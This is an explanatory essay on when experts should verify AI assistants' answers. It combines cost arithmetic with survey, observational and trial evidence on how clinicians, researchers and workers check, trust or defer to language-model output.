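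Checking the assistant's answers can be worthwhile even when using the assistant isn't. At 60% reliability, using the assistant with the ten-minute check now takes about 77 minutes on average, compared with 39 when the check was perfect. Missed errors account for 40 of the 77 minutes, although only one answer in 25 contains a missed error. If the engineer made no errors working by hand, it would be better not to use the assistant.

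Many tools that speed up checking could therefore do harm if they also make it less reliable. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways to help people check AI answers about a document. Participants worked faster with either retrieved passages or an AI-written explanation than with the full document alone, but the explanations made them rely more on the answers and notice fewer of the wrong ones. In the example above, if an explanation halves the checking time to five minutes but lowers the share of errors caught from 90% to 70%, the average total time rises from 77 minutes to 147. Asking the assistant "are you sure?" is also very quick, but it may catch few errors because the reply comes from the same system that made the claim.

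It is better to direct the effort to the answers that need it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays of how uncertain a language model was. When people saw the uncertainty for an answer as a whole, they reported looking up 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones on the internet. Without an uncertainty display, the two rates did not differ significantly. The display helped, but people still didn't look up nearly half of the wrong answers.

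The timing of a check can also change R. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) studied AI agents doing tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Checking at chosen points along the way, instead of only at the end, cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds. People had fewer steps to review at each check, and early errors spoiled less of the later work. When the error came late, the extra checks took slightly more time than they saved.

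### Very large losses, and the expert's own mistakes

If a missed error wastes 100,000 minutes, about a year's work, it is worth spending up to 15 hours checking an answer from an assistant that is right 99% of the time. Chu and Huang (2026) note in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* that severe consequences can justify checking even reliable work, though a check that cannot change the decision is worth nothing. But a ten-minute check that catches 90% of errors still misses an error in one of every thousand answers. The average loss is 100 minutes per answer, which is more than the whole task takes by hand. When a missed error wastes this much time, the minutes saved by using the assistant hardly matter, and the choice between using it and working by hand depends on which lets fewer errors through.

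That comparison has to include the expert's own errors. Suppose a share e of the work done by hand contains an error that nobody catches, and each such error again wastes 1,000 minutes. Doing the task by hand then takes an average of 60 + 1,000e minutes, including the time lost to errors. Using the assistant takes 77 + 360e, because the engineer redoes 36% of the answers by hand and makes errors in them at the same rate. The two are equal when e is about 2.6%. An engineer with an error rate of 5% therefore does better with the assistant, even though it is wrong 40% of the time (95 minutes against 110), while one with an error rate of 1% does better without it (70 minutes against 80).

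Fok and Weld include this comparison in their definition of good reliance. The usual definition, used in the table of four outcomes in the first section, depends on whether the AI was right on that occasion. They call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. Someone who is right 60% of the time acts sensibly by accepting advice from a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the advice is wrong.

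They also give an example of a very unreliable AI that helps. Avery can classify 80% of a set of images correctly, Blake 50%, and the AI only 10%, but the AI's explanations let both of them see immediately whether it is right. They accept its correct answers and do the rest themselves, which raises Avery's accuracy to 82% and Blake's to 55%, even though nobody would trust the system. But it may not save them time. If classifying an image after a wrong answer takes as long as it would have without the AI, an assistant that is right 10% of the time saves time only when asking and checking together take less than a tenth of that time.

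### When someone else pays for the error

Often one person spends V and another suffers L. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, accepts it without checking and finishes in six. The second analyst spends 28 fewer minutes on the brief, but someone else will have to find and correct the two figures.

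Suppose a missed error wastes 1,000 minutes in total, but only 50 of them fall on the expert who used the assistant. L − R is then negative for the expert, because finding the error means 60 minutes of extra work and missing it means only 50. Even a check that took no time would not save the expert time, though the expert may still check out of conscience or professional pride.

Sanctions change this by moving part of L back onto the person who can check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because courts punish those who file invented citations, as in *Mata v. Avianca*. Others still do some of the checking. According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), attorneys, law clerks and judges mostly verify citations by hand. As drafting gets easier, courts will probably receive more filings, so total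 checking can grow even if each filing contains fewer false citations.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that, across the whole economy, the cost of producing work with AI falls much faster than the cost of human checking. Businesses therefore have a growing incentive to use unverified output, and hidden risks build up. In those cases, an untrusted answer saves time mainly because people skip the check.

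### Answers that only have to prompt a thought

The engineer wanted an answer to use, but experts also ask for things they can ignore without losing much, such as a list of possibilities, an objection or a second opinion. If one of these is wrong, the expert doesn't need to replace it, so R is close to zero.

Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, and 12 had encountered hallucinations or other false or contradictory answers. Fourteen used it as a source of ideas, most often for possible diagnoses in unclear cases. One of them said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Nine used it to check a judgement they had already made. One explained that a hospital doctor can just call a senior physician, while a doctor alone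 in a practice is more inclined to ask AI.

A list of possible diagnoses can save a doctor time even if most of it is wrong. The doctor doesn't need to trust the list, only to recognise a good suggestion in it. Suppose it takes two minutes to get a list and dismiss the implausible items, and one list in 20 contains an overlooked possibility that saves an hour later on. The average saving is three minutes per list, one minute more than the doctor spends on it, even though 19 lists in 20 add nothing.

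This saves time only while bad suggestions take little time to deal with. Four of the trainees worried that AI leads to too many tests. If one list in 20 also leads to a pointless test that takes half an hour, the average time spent per list rises from two minutes to three and a half, which cancels the time saved. This estimate doesn't include any harm or worry to the patient.

Second opinions carry a different risk, a false sense of security, which nine trainees mentioned. One described how a leading question can get the AI to confirm whatever the doctor already thinks. Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is right 80% of the time, and the AI agrees with 90% of the right diagnoses and 30% of the wrong ones. Its agreement then raises the chance that the doctor is right to 92%. If leading questions make it agree with 80% of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance only to 82%, though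 the doctor may feel just as reassured.

Twelve of the 17 trainees interviewed said they checked answers against guidelines or standard reference works when something didn't fit, and nine used their own medical knowledge to judge whether an answer was plausible. Their accounts show how doctors can use a source they distrust, but not whether the suggestions improved their diagnoses. The interviews included no one who avoids AI, and three trainees admitted that its answers had strongly influenced them or nearly done so.

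A first draft is partly an answer and partly a prompt to thought. A writer may find it easier to correct a mediocre draft than to start from an empty page, and can keep the good paragraphs. But because a draft also suggests what the finished text should cover, the writer can easily overlook what it omits.

### Dropping the tasks that don't pay

Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate student workers at a US university for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, about why they keep using language models despite their flaws. All but one used them, 35 described hallucinations as a risk, and 31 checked output against sources other than a language model. The researchers concluded that the tool saves time only where prompting, verifying and repairing together take less time than the work they replace, as in the cost model above.

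Twenty-two participants had stopped using language models for particular tasks while still using them for others. One stopped asking for research papers because the model kept inventing them, and sorting through the invented papers would "take me as much time or more" than finding real ones. Another spent two hours trying to get a model to write data-processing code, then learned how to do it from documentation and videos in 30 minutes. Those two hours count toward G, because they were spent before the model had produced anything worth checking.

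Thirty-three participants justified their use by keeping it to tedious work in which mistakes did little harm. This selection may explain much of the gap between trust and use. A survey question about trust covers everything an assistant might do, but people use one day to day only for the tasks they have selected. Someone may think an assistant is wrong about half of all possible questions and still use it all day for the kinds it gets right or that are quick to check.

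For some tasks it is best not to ask a model. One participant received an answer that recommended sterilising live frogs with ethanol, which would have killed the frogs, but the participant knew it was wrong. When a missed error would be that serious, people have to decide before they see an answer whether they could reliably catch a bad one.

Viana and colleagues don't think time savings fully explain why people keep using AI. Seventeen participants cited demands from their institution, and 15 cited the fact that everyone around them used AI. The researchers describe much of this use as compliance, which people keep up by doing checks that nobody else sees. On this view, someone may keep using an assistant even if it saves them no time, because refusing seems riskier. Twenty-nine participants cited efficiency, but the interviews didn't measure it, and people who feel they have to use a tool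 have a reason to believe it helps. The participants were also students at one university, so the pressures on established professionals may differ.

### What the expert doesn't know beforehand

The cost model treats p and V as known, but before seeing the answer, an expert has to decide whether to ask. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that an answer's length is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. A short reply can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. An expert can limit the time lost by abandoning a check that drags on. In the original example, someone who gives up after ten minutes of checking and does the calculation by hand spends 75 minutes instead of 60.

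Reliability is even harder to know. An assistant's general accuracy figure is a poor guide to its accuracy on one specialist's questions, and learning its reliability from experience requires a lot of checking. In one of Lijo's examples, checking is no longer worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident of that, an expert would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Few people keep such records, and a new version of the assistant may make them out of date.

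Experts who misjudge an assistant's reliability usually lose less time by underestimating it than by overestimating it. In the same example, someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses about 33 minutes overall because of the errors they miss. If they instead think errors are ten times more common than they are, they lose about seven minutes to unnecessary checking. This supports mild distrust, but only for people who keep using the assistant, because the calculation leaves out what people lose by avoiding a tool that could have helped them.

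Few people probably do anything like this arithmetic. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people most often gave time pressure as their reason for wanting AI help with writing, but it barely predicted when they preferred that help. Only 1.3% of their explanations mentioned that the result would be easy to check. The maze studies suggest that people may still respond to the effort of checking without putting it into words, but their own accounts are a poor guide to how they decide.

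Some people use rules of thumb that resemble the formula. A quarter of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said they check more when a mistake would matter more. One was also more likely to check when an answer seemed illogical, or when their own knowledge wasn't enough to judge it. The first habit corresponds to a high L and the second to a low p. The third is harder to follow, because people take longest to check the answers they know least about.

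## Do experts who doubt the output check it?

An expert who doubts a model's answer can check it, throw it away or use it anyway. Most of what we know about how often experts check comes from asking them, though in a few studies researchers watched people at work or read their conversations with models.

### Staff at a Romanian hospital

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara and its affiliated medical university between January and March 2026. They analysed answers from 126 physicians, residents (doctors in specialist training), nurses and public health specialists. Of these, 56 used a language model for clinical documents at least once a week. They mostly used ChatGPT, mainly for referral letters and discharge summaries, which other clinicians read and act on.

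These 56 users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in a patient's record. Thirty-six of them (64.3%) had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care, such as a wrong dose, an invented finding or a missing diagnosis.

The typical user was slightly more inclined to doubt the output than to believe it. Users' trust in its accuracy averaged 44.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, compared with 31.6 among the other staff. The typical user still left about three outputs in ten without a full check.

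Users were about as likely to worry about factual errors (73.2%) as non-users (77.1%), so this worry probably isn't what stops people from using language models. Non-users were about twice as likely as users to worry about patient confidentiality (65.7% against 30.4%) and legal liability (50% against 25%).

Users who trusted the output more tended to check it less. The rank correlation, which compares users' order on trust with their order on checking, was −0.31. With only 56 users, the true figure could plausibly be from −0.53 to −0.06. Users who had come across a relevant error said they verified 74.1% of outputs, while the others said they verified 63.5%.

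Stoiacovici and colleagues suggest that bad experiences may make people more careful. But people who read every line also find more errors, and someone who rarely checks may keep trusting the model because they never see its mistakes. The 64.3% figure includes only users who noticed an error.

Whether 70% is too low depends on which outputs the users skip. Suppose ten drafts in 100 contain a serious error and a full check catches 90% of these. If users skip 30 drafts at random, about 3.7 errors get through. If they skip 30 routine letters of which only 2% contain an error, about 1.5 get through, not much more than the one that would if they checked everything. Stoiacovici and colleagues say they can't tell this kind of selective review from complacency in their data.

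The 70.3% is also the users' own estimate, and nobody compared it with the documents. Clinicians have an obvious reason to overstate how much they check patient records when a researcher asks. But the measure counts only line-by-line verification, so it misses some useful checks, such as a doctor skimming a letter and confirming only the dose. The survey covers one centre, and fewer than half of the people invited replied.

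### Watching researchers work

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use a language model for half an hour each. The researchers chose their own tasks and tools and talked through what they were doing. They didn't know beforehand that the study was about verification. Eleven were PhD students and five were postdocs. Ten had worked on their topic for a year or less, so many of them were still becoming experts in it.

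Nine people said outright that they didn't trust language models but used them because they were useful. Their distrust often led them to check the output. People who had already seen invented references looked up new references in Google Scholar, and those searching for literature were particularly careful about sources.

They were less careful with other tasks. Of the three people looking for research ideas, two didn't check the sources the model gave, and one explained, "It's the idea that counts." People summarising a paper they knew checked when something clashed with what they remembered, but they often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, even though they were less able to notice mistakes in them.

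Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other work. This can save a lot of time, since many answers are never used that way, but an unchecked claim can influence what someone reads and thinks for weeks. The sessions lasted an hour, so the study can't show how many postponed checks ever took place.

An expert might also stop checking after one successful check. A postdoc who had received inaccurate quotations from models before looked up one of four quotations from a paper, found it was essentially right, and didn't check the other three.

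*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 192 people in German-speaking countries, most of them employed and about a quarter of them students. Among those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. But summaries were a weakness here too, as some of those who said they always verified also admitted to relying on them uncritically. This may be because checking a summary properly requires reading the original, which people ask for a summary to avoid.

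In the same survey, 49% said hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss. Losing trust didn't always change how much people used the model. One participant had become a bit suspicious but wrote, "I still don't use ChatGPT any less."

### What a conversation log can show

Logs don't rely on people's descriptions of their own habits, which can be too flattering. Biswas and Lin used another language model to label what users did after receiving a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of cases, users checked the answer in their next message, for example by asking for a source, or challenged it, for example by pointing out an error. In the other 71.3%, they carried on without any visible check.

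People may have checked some of the 71% of answers they appear to accept unchecked. Someone who opens a source, reads it and comes back with a new question has checked the answer, but the log shows only the new question. A programmer who runs generated code successfully and asks for the next function also appears to have accepted it without checking. If the code fails and the programmer complains, the same test is recorded as a challenge.

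The 28.7% also includes weak checks, such as asking the model whether it is sure. It leaves out conversations that stopped after the answer, including those where the user gave up on the model or went elsewhere to check. People may therefore check more or less often than the figure suggests.

Logs are better at showing where people question answers openly. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. The difference may simply be that technical failures are easier to notice, since users complain when a program crashes but a letter with a missing fact still reads well.

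This evidence doesn't show whether experts who doubt the output check it more than experts who trust it. The conversations come from the general public, and the logs don't record users' expertise or how much they trusted the answer.

### Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) come closer to an answer in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* because they asked about confidence and behaviour for the same task. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 real examples of this use and reported thinking critically in 555 of them (59%).

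Critical thinking here includes setting goals and rewriting a request, but checking was a large part of it. In their written answers, 125 participants described testing output against objective criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources.

Lee and colleagues then estimated how each kind of confidence, measured on a five-point scale, related to critical thinking when the others stayed the same. The last column of this table converts their coefficients into probabilities for someone who would otherwise have a 50% chance of thinking critically.

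| Increase | Coefficient | Chance of critical thinking, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One point more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | 33% |
| One point more confidence in one's own ability to do it | +0.26 | 56% |
| One point more confidence in evaluating the AI's output | +0.31 | 58% |
| One standard deviation more general trust in generative AI | −0.01 | 50% |

Critical thinking was more common among people who had more confidence in themselves and less in the AI. By these figures, a domain expert who knows the task well and doubts the AI's ability to do it is the most likely to think critically. This is the best evidence in this survey that sceptical experts check the output.

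General trust in AI made no difference to checking once the statistical model included confidence in the AI for the particular task, so an ordinary trust survey is a poor way to predict who will check. An accountant who distrusts generative AI in general may still feel sure that it can tidy up an email, and will probably send the email without much thought.

The survey has the usual weaknesses of self-report, and participants saw examples of critical thinking before they were asked about their own, which may have led some to remember more of it. Participants came from many occupations, and 72% were under 35. They rated their own self-confidence, so some who rated it highly may not have been especially skilled. The results also can't show whether confidence in the AI reduces critical thinking or whether people who look less closely at its output become more confident in it.

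### How closely does reliance follow trust?

Researchers studied this question with other machines long before chatbots appeared. For the literature review in the doctoral dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected 25 correlations between how much people said they trusted an automated system and how much they used it or followed its advice. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour.

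The individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The 0.71 came from just six people, and another result from six people in the same paper was −0.16. The average also combines different behaviours, such as switching a system on and obeying its alarms. The studies date from 1992 to 2022, too early to include today's chatbots. But *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the journal version of the review, also describes the correlation across people as "quite low". It reports that when experiments made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it.

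Trust might predict checking better than it predicts use. Patton reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and how much people monitored a system, the same as the figure from the Romanian hospital. The match is weak evidence because Patton's average comes from only three correlations, two from the same 35 people and one from six people.

It also leaves out a fourth study, in which 45 people could click to see more information before accepting or rejecting a system's suggestion. In that study, clicking correlated positively with trust, at 0.35. Patton excluded it because clicking and reading take more effort than glancing at a display. But checking a chatbot's claim usually means opening and reading something, so this study may be the most relevant of the four. Including it weakens the average correlation to −0.14.

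*Adjust for Trust* (2025), by contrast, found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and accepting an AI's help. Participants also accepted more wrong advice when their trust was higher and rejected more correct advice when it was lower. But the researchers pooled all the decisions made at each level of trust and calculated the correlations from one acceptance rate per level, which averages out most of the differences between individual decisions.

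For example, suppose there are ten levels of trust, with the same number of decisions at each. People accept 50% of the advice at the lowest level, and the rate rises by two percentage points per level to 68% at the highest. The correlation between trust and acceptance is 1 across the ten levels, but only about 0.12 across the individual decisions. Trust can therefore have a steady effect on average and still be a poor predictor of what one expert will do with one answer.

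Research on recent AI systems also finds that people's behaviour does not always match their trust. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* reports that when people's trust fell, their reliance did not consistently fall too. The *PaperTrail* experiment described earlier found a similar gap between trust and behaviour.

Trust appears to matter more when researchers ask people what they plan to do. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predicted the intention to use AI. But stated intentions are weaker evidence than observed behavior of what people do when they are busy.

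### Why doubt often changes so little

Lack of time is one reason people don't check output they doubt. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 44 of the 319 participants said they lacked the time to think critically. One worked in sales, had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, and used AI to save time. Someone in that position could believe that one message in five contains a mistake and still send them all without checking them.

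A heavier workload can reduce checking even as trust falls. Patton describes an experiment in which people trusted an automated system less as their workload rose, but also spent less time looking at it. In another, people also looked at the system less, but their trust didn't change. The few studies on how workload affects whether people follow a system's advice gave mixed results, so a heavier workload probably doesn't always make people rely on the system more. But people whose attention is fully taken up have little left for checking, whatever they think of the system.

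People also compare the system with themselves. In Patton's own experiments, participants managed a simulated warehouse or tried to detect hostile ships, and they used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in their own ability. A doctor writing a letter in a second language may trust a model's grammar only moderately but trust their own even less. That doctor has good reason to use the model but little ability to correct it. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 58 people said they had difficulty inspecting the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know enough about the subject.

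Reliance on AI also depends on the alternatives. *Do We Know What They Know We Know? (2026)* found that students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on the AI more. They rated the experts higher as sources of knowledge but lower on "social affordances", which roughly means how easy it feels to turn to them. A student who is embarrassed to ask a professor a basic question may ask a chatbot instead, without believing that it knows more. A doctor who practises alone can also find a chatbot easier to turn to than a colleague.

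Some people skip checks out of habit, which is harder to measure but easy to recognise in their accounts. One worker in Lee and colleagues' survey asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and "just never thought about" whether to question the result. Fifty-five participants said some tasks were too trivial for critical thinking. Skipping a check on a trivial task may be sensible, but someone who does so all day may also skip one on a task that only looks trivial.

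Accountability can lead people to check the output or to leave checking to someone else. A participant preparing documents for a pharmacist's professional review double-checked them because an error could lead to suspension, which was a reason to check however good the model was. Another, who wrote marketing campaigns, left verification to teammates. Eleven participants gave this kind of reason, saying that checking wasn't part of their job. Leaving it to colleagues works if they know they have to do it.

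Trust in the AI or reliance on it was still the most common obstacle to critical thinking in the workers' written answers, with 83 participants mentioning it. Reducing misplaced trust would probably increase checking somewhat, but the salesperson would still be short of time and the student would still lack an approachable professor.

### Does distrust guarantee checking?

A hospital manager who learns that the doctors don't trust ChatGPT has only limited reason to feel reassured. The evidence indicates that people who trust a model less for a particular task tend to scrutinise its output more. It doesn't show that they always check, and even when they do, an error may go uncorrected.

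Six of the researchers observed by Visani Scozzi and colleagues noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without looking further. One saw that a summary gave the wrong version of a model's name and decided that it didn't matter for the purpose. That may well have been right, since the same person carefully checked where the paper's data came from. But each of the six had to judge whether an error was harmless or a sign of worse ones.

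Experts can also distrust a tool but trust the part of its output that is wrong. Another researcher distrusted a specialised research chatbot but trusted its label describing a paper as a systematic review. The label was wrong, and the researcher, who didn't want systematic reviews, discarded the paper. A third needed sources in a new research area and asked the model for them three times. It invented references in a convincing academic format, and the researcher had to look outside the chatbot to find out that one of them didn't exist.

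The manager would learn more from examining the documents than from asking about trust again. Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend that independent reviewers examine records to see whether clinicians who say they verify more leave fewer errors and omissions. Reviewers could compare a sample of the model's drafts with the final letters and the patients' notes. If an allergy in the notes is missing from both the draft and the final letter, either nobody checked the draft or the check failed, and the doctor's opinion of ChatGPT did not protect the patient.

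## Does expertise protect against wrong output?

A doctor who reads a drafted letter line by line can still miss a wrong dose. Checking works only as well as the checker can tell wrong output from right, and distrusting the output doesn't give them that skill. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed partly from work on radar operators, treats the skill and the distrust separately. It applies whenever someone must decide, case by case, whether something is there, such as an aircraft on a screen or an error in a draft.

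Suppose an assistant gives two experts the same 100 answers, 80 of them right and 20 wrong:

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 40 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Share of wrong answers rejected | 50% | 80% |
| Share of right answers rejected | 50% | 5% |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 50 | 92 |

The first expert is more distrustful, rejecting 50 answers while the second rejects 20. But the first expert still accepts ten wrong answers, while the second accepts only four. The first expert rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, which is no better than rejecting answers at random.

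Let H (for "hits") be the share of wrong answers an expert rejects, and F (for "false alarms") the share of right answers the expert rejects. The theory's two measures are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the expert separates wrong answers from right ones. It is 0 for the first expert and about 2.5 for the second. The criterion, c, is lower when the expert rejects answers more readily. It is 0 for the first expert and 0.4 for the second.

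General distrust lowers c but does not change d′. If the second expert reads about lawyers punished for invented citations and becomes more suspicious of everything, c might fall from 0.4 to −0.1. This expert would then miss about two errors instead of four but reject ten right answers instead of four, which is worthwhile if a missed error would do serious harm. The same change would help the first expert catch about four more errors, but this expert would also reject 15 more right answers.

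Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory proposed measuring trust in language models this way in *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025). Their concern was nuclear power, where staff could misuse an unreliable model or neglect a reliable one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI systems and must notice inaccurate or unfair outputs. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same two formulas to the models themselves as they decide whether to refuse a request. It found that standing instructions mainly changed how readily the models refused.

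According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, primary care clinicians in Kenya seem to have lost confidence in an AI adviser when some of its responses didn't suit their patients, and they then ignored many recommendations that would have helped.

Real experts can do much worse than the second expert in the example. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct ratings, a d′ of about 1.1. At that rate, they would miss about 11 of 20 wrong answers. They caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

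### Doctors shown wrong advice

The clearest case of expertise protecting people comes from breast radiology. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Half the estimates were deliberately wrong. Ten trainees were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

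The advanced trainees chose the right next step for 90.7% of patients when the AI's risk estimate was right and 89.3% when it was wrong. The early trainees' accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. When the patient had cancer, they were right 92% of the time with an accurate estimate and 48% with a misleading one.

The advanced group trusted the AI's right estimates more than the early group did, and its wrong estimates less. On a scale from 1 to 5, the advanced group's median confidence was 5 in the right estimates and 1 in the wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for the early group. In Lee and See's terms, the advanced trainees' trust had much better resolution.

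These errors were fairly easy to spot for anyone who knew the subject. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the trainees read a description of the scan instead of interpreting it themselves. Experience protected people less in an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In it, 27 radiologists read real mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI that was not a language model. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the system some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Very experienced readers therefore did much better than inexperienced ones when the AI was wrong, but they still misrated most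 of those mammograms.

Training in using AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from mid-2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

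The group whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three patients without planted errors, the first group must have scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Participants didn't have to look at the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

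The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did. A physician who ignored a wrong recommendation but couldn't find the diagnosis alone would also have scored below one who received the right answer. Part of the 14-point difference may therefore come from the help that correct recommendations gave the other group. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 AI-trained physicians. Three of the six recommendations again contained errors, and physicians who also saw warning signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

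Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with a different kind of AI from a language model, an algorithm that predicts the chance of an emergency. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern about ten patients. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the algorithm was most wrong, performance got worse by more than 100% on the researchers' measure, although everyone could see the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. Notes explaining the relevant data had little effect compared with the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. Because only 12 participants were qualified nurses, the experiment is mainly evidence about students, but it shows that people can follow a wrong prediction without any fluent text to persuade them.

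### Good advice that experts turn down

Tests with planted errors favor suspicion, because an expert who ignores the AI loses nothing when it is wrong. Ignoring it does harm only when the AI is right and the expert is wrong.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, listed up to three diagnoses for each of several difficult cases. One group worked without AI, while the other answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise the list.

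Doctors listed the right diagnosis in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone listed it in 77.1%. The AI helped the doctors a great deal, but they would have scored about 20 percentage points higher if they had copied its answers.

In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a bad suggestion. The 69 seem to include every right first answer, even where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so the error rate among doctors who saw a bad suggestion was probably higher than one in 69. Still, the doctors missed 93 corrections and made only one new error, so they were good at resisting wrong advice partly because they resisted advice in general, including correct advice.

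By Fok and Weld's standard of strategy-graded reliance, the doctors should have deferred to GPT-5 much more often. But they had no way of knowing that it would be right in 77% of these cases. The cases also differed from real practice because the relevant facts had already been collected and there was a single diagnosis to find. A doctor who learns to copy the AI on such cases may do badly with real patients whose histories are incomplete.

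Other diagnostic trials show the same order. In one by Everett and colleagues, cited by Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on how they worked with it, while the AI alone scored 90%. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the median score among 50 physicians was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored about 16 points higher than either group. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the trial didn't identify doctors' overconfidence as the cause of this gap. A chatbot also helps only if the doctor knows what to ask it.

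*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that experts tend to discount even superior advice, while novices tend to follow poor advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance, though the paper also mentions physicians who gave up correct diagnoses to match an AI's.

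How much harm discounting does depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to the better of the two working alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. As models improve, they will outperform more experts, and a habit of discounting that once did little harm will do more.

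People working with a more accurate AI can still outperform it, though. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed legal cases that a court can decide without hearing from the defendant. Working alone, they were less accurate than the AI assistant on every requirement. With its help, they were generally more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone, because they adopted most of its correct recommendations and caught most of its mistakes. The review was divided into separate requirements, which may have made it easier to accept some recommendations and reject others.

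### Twenty professionals and a hidden flaw

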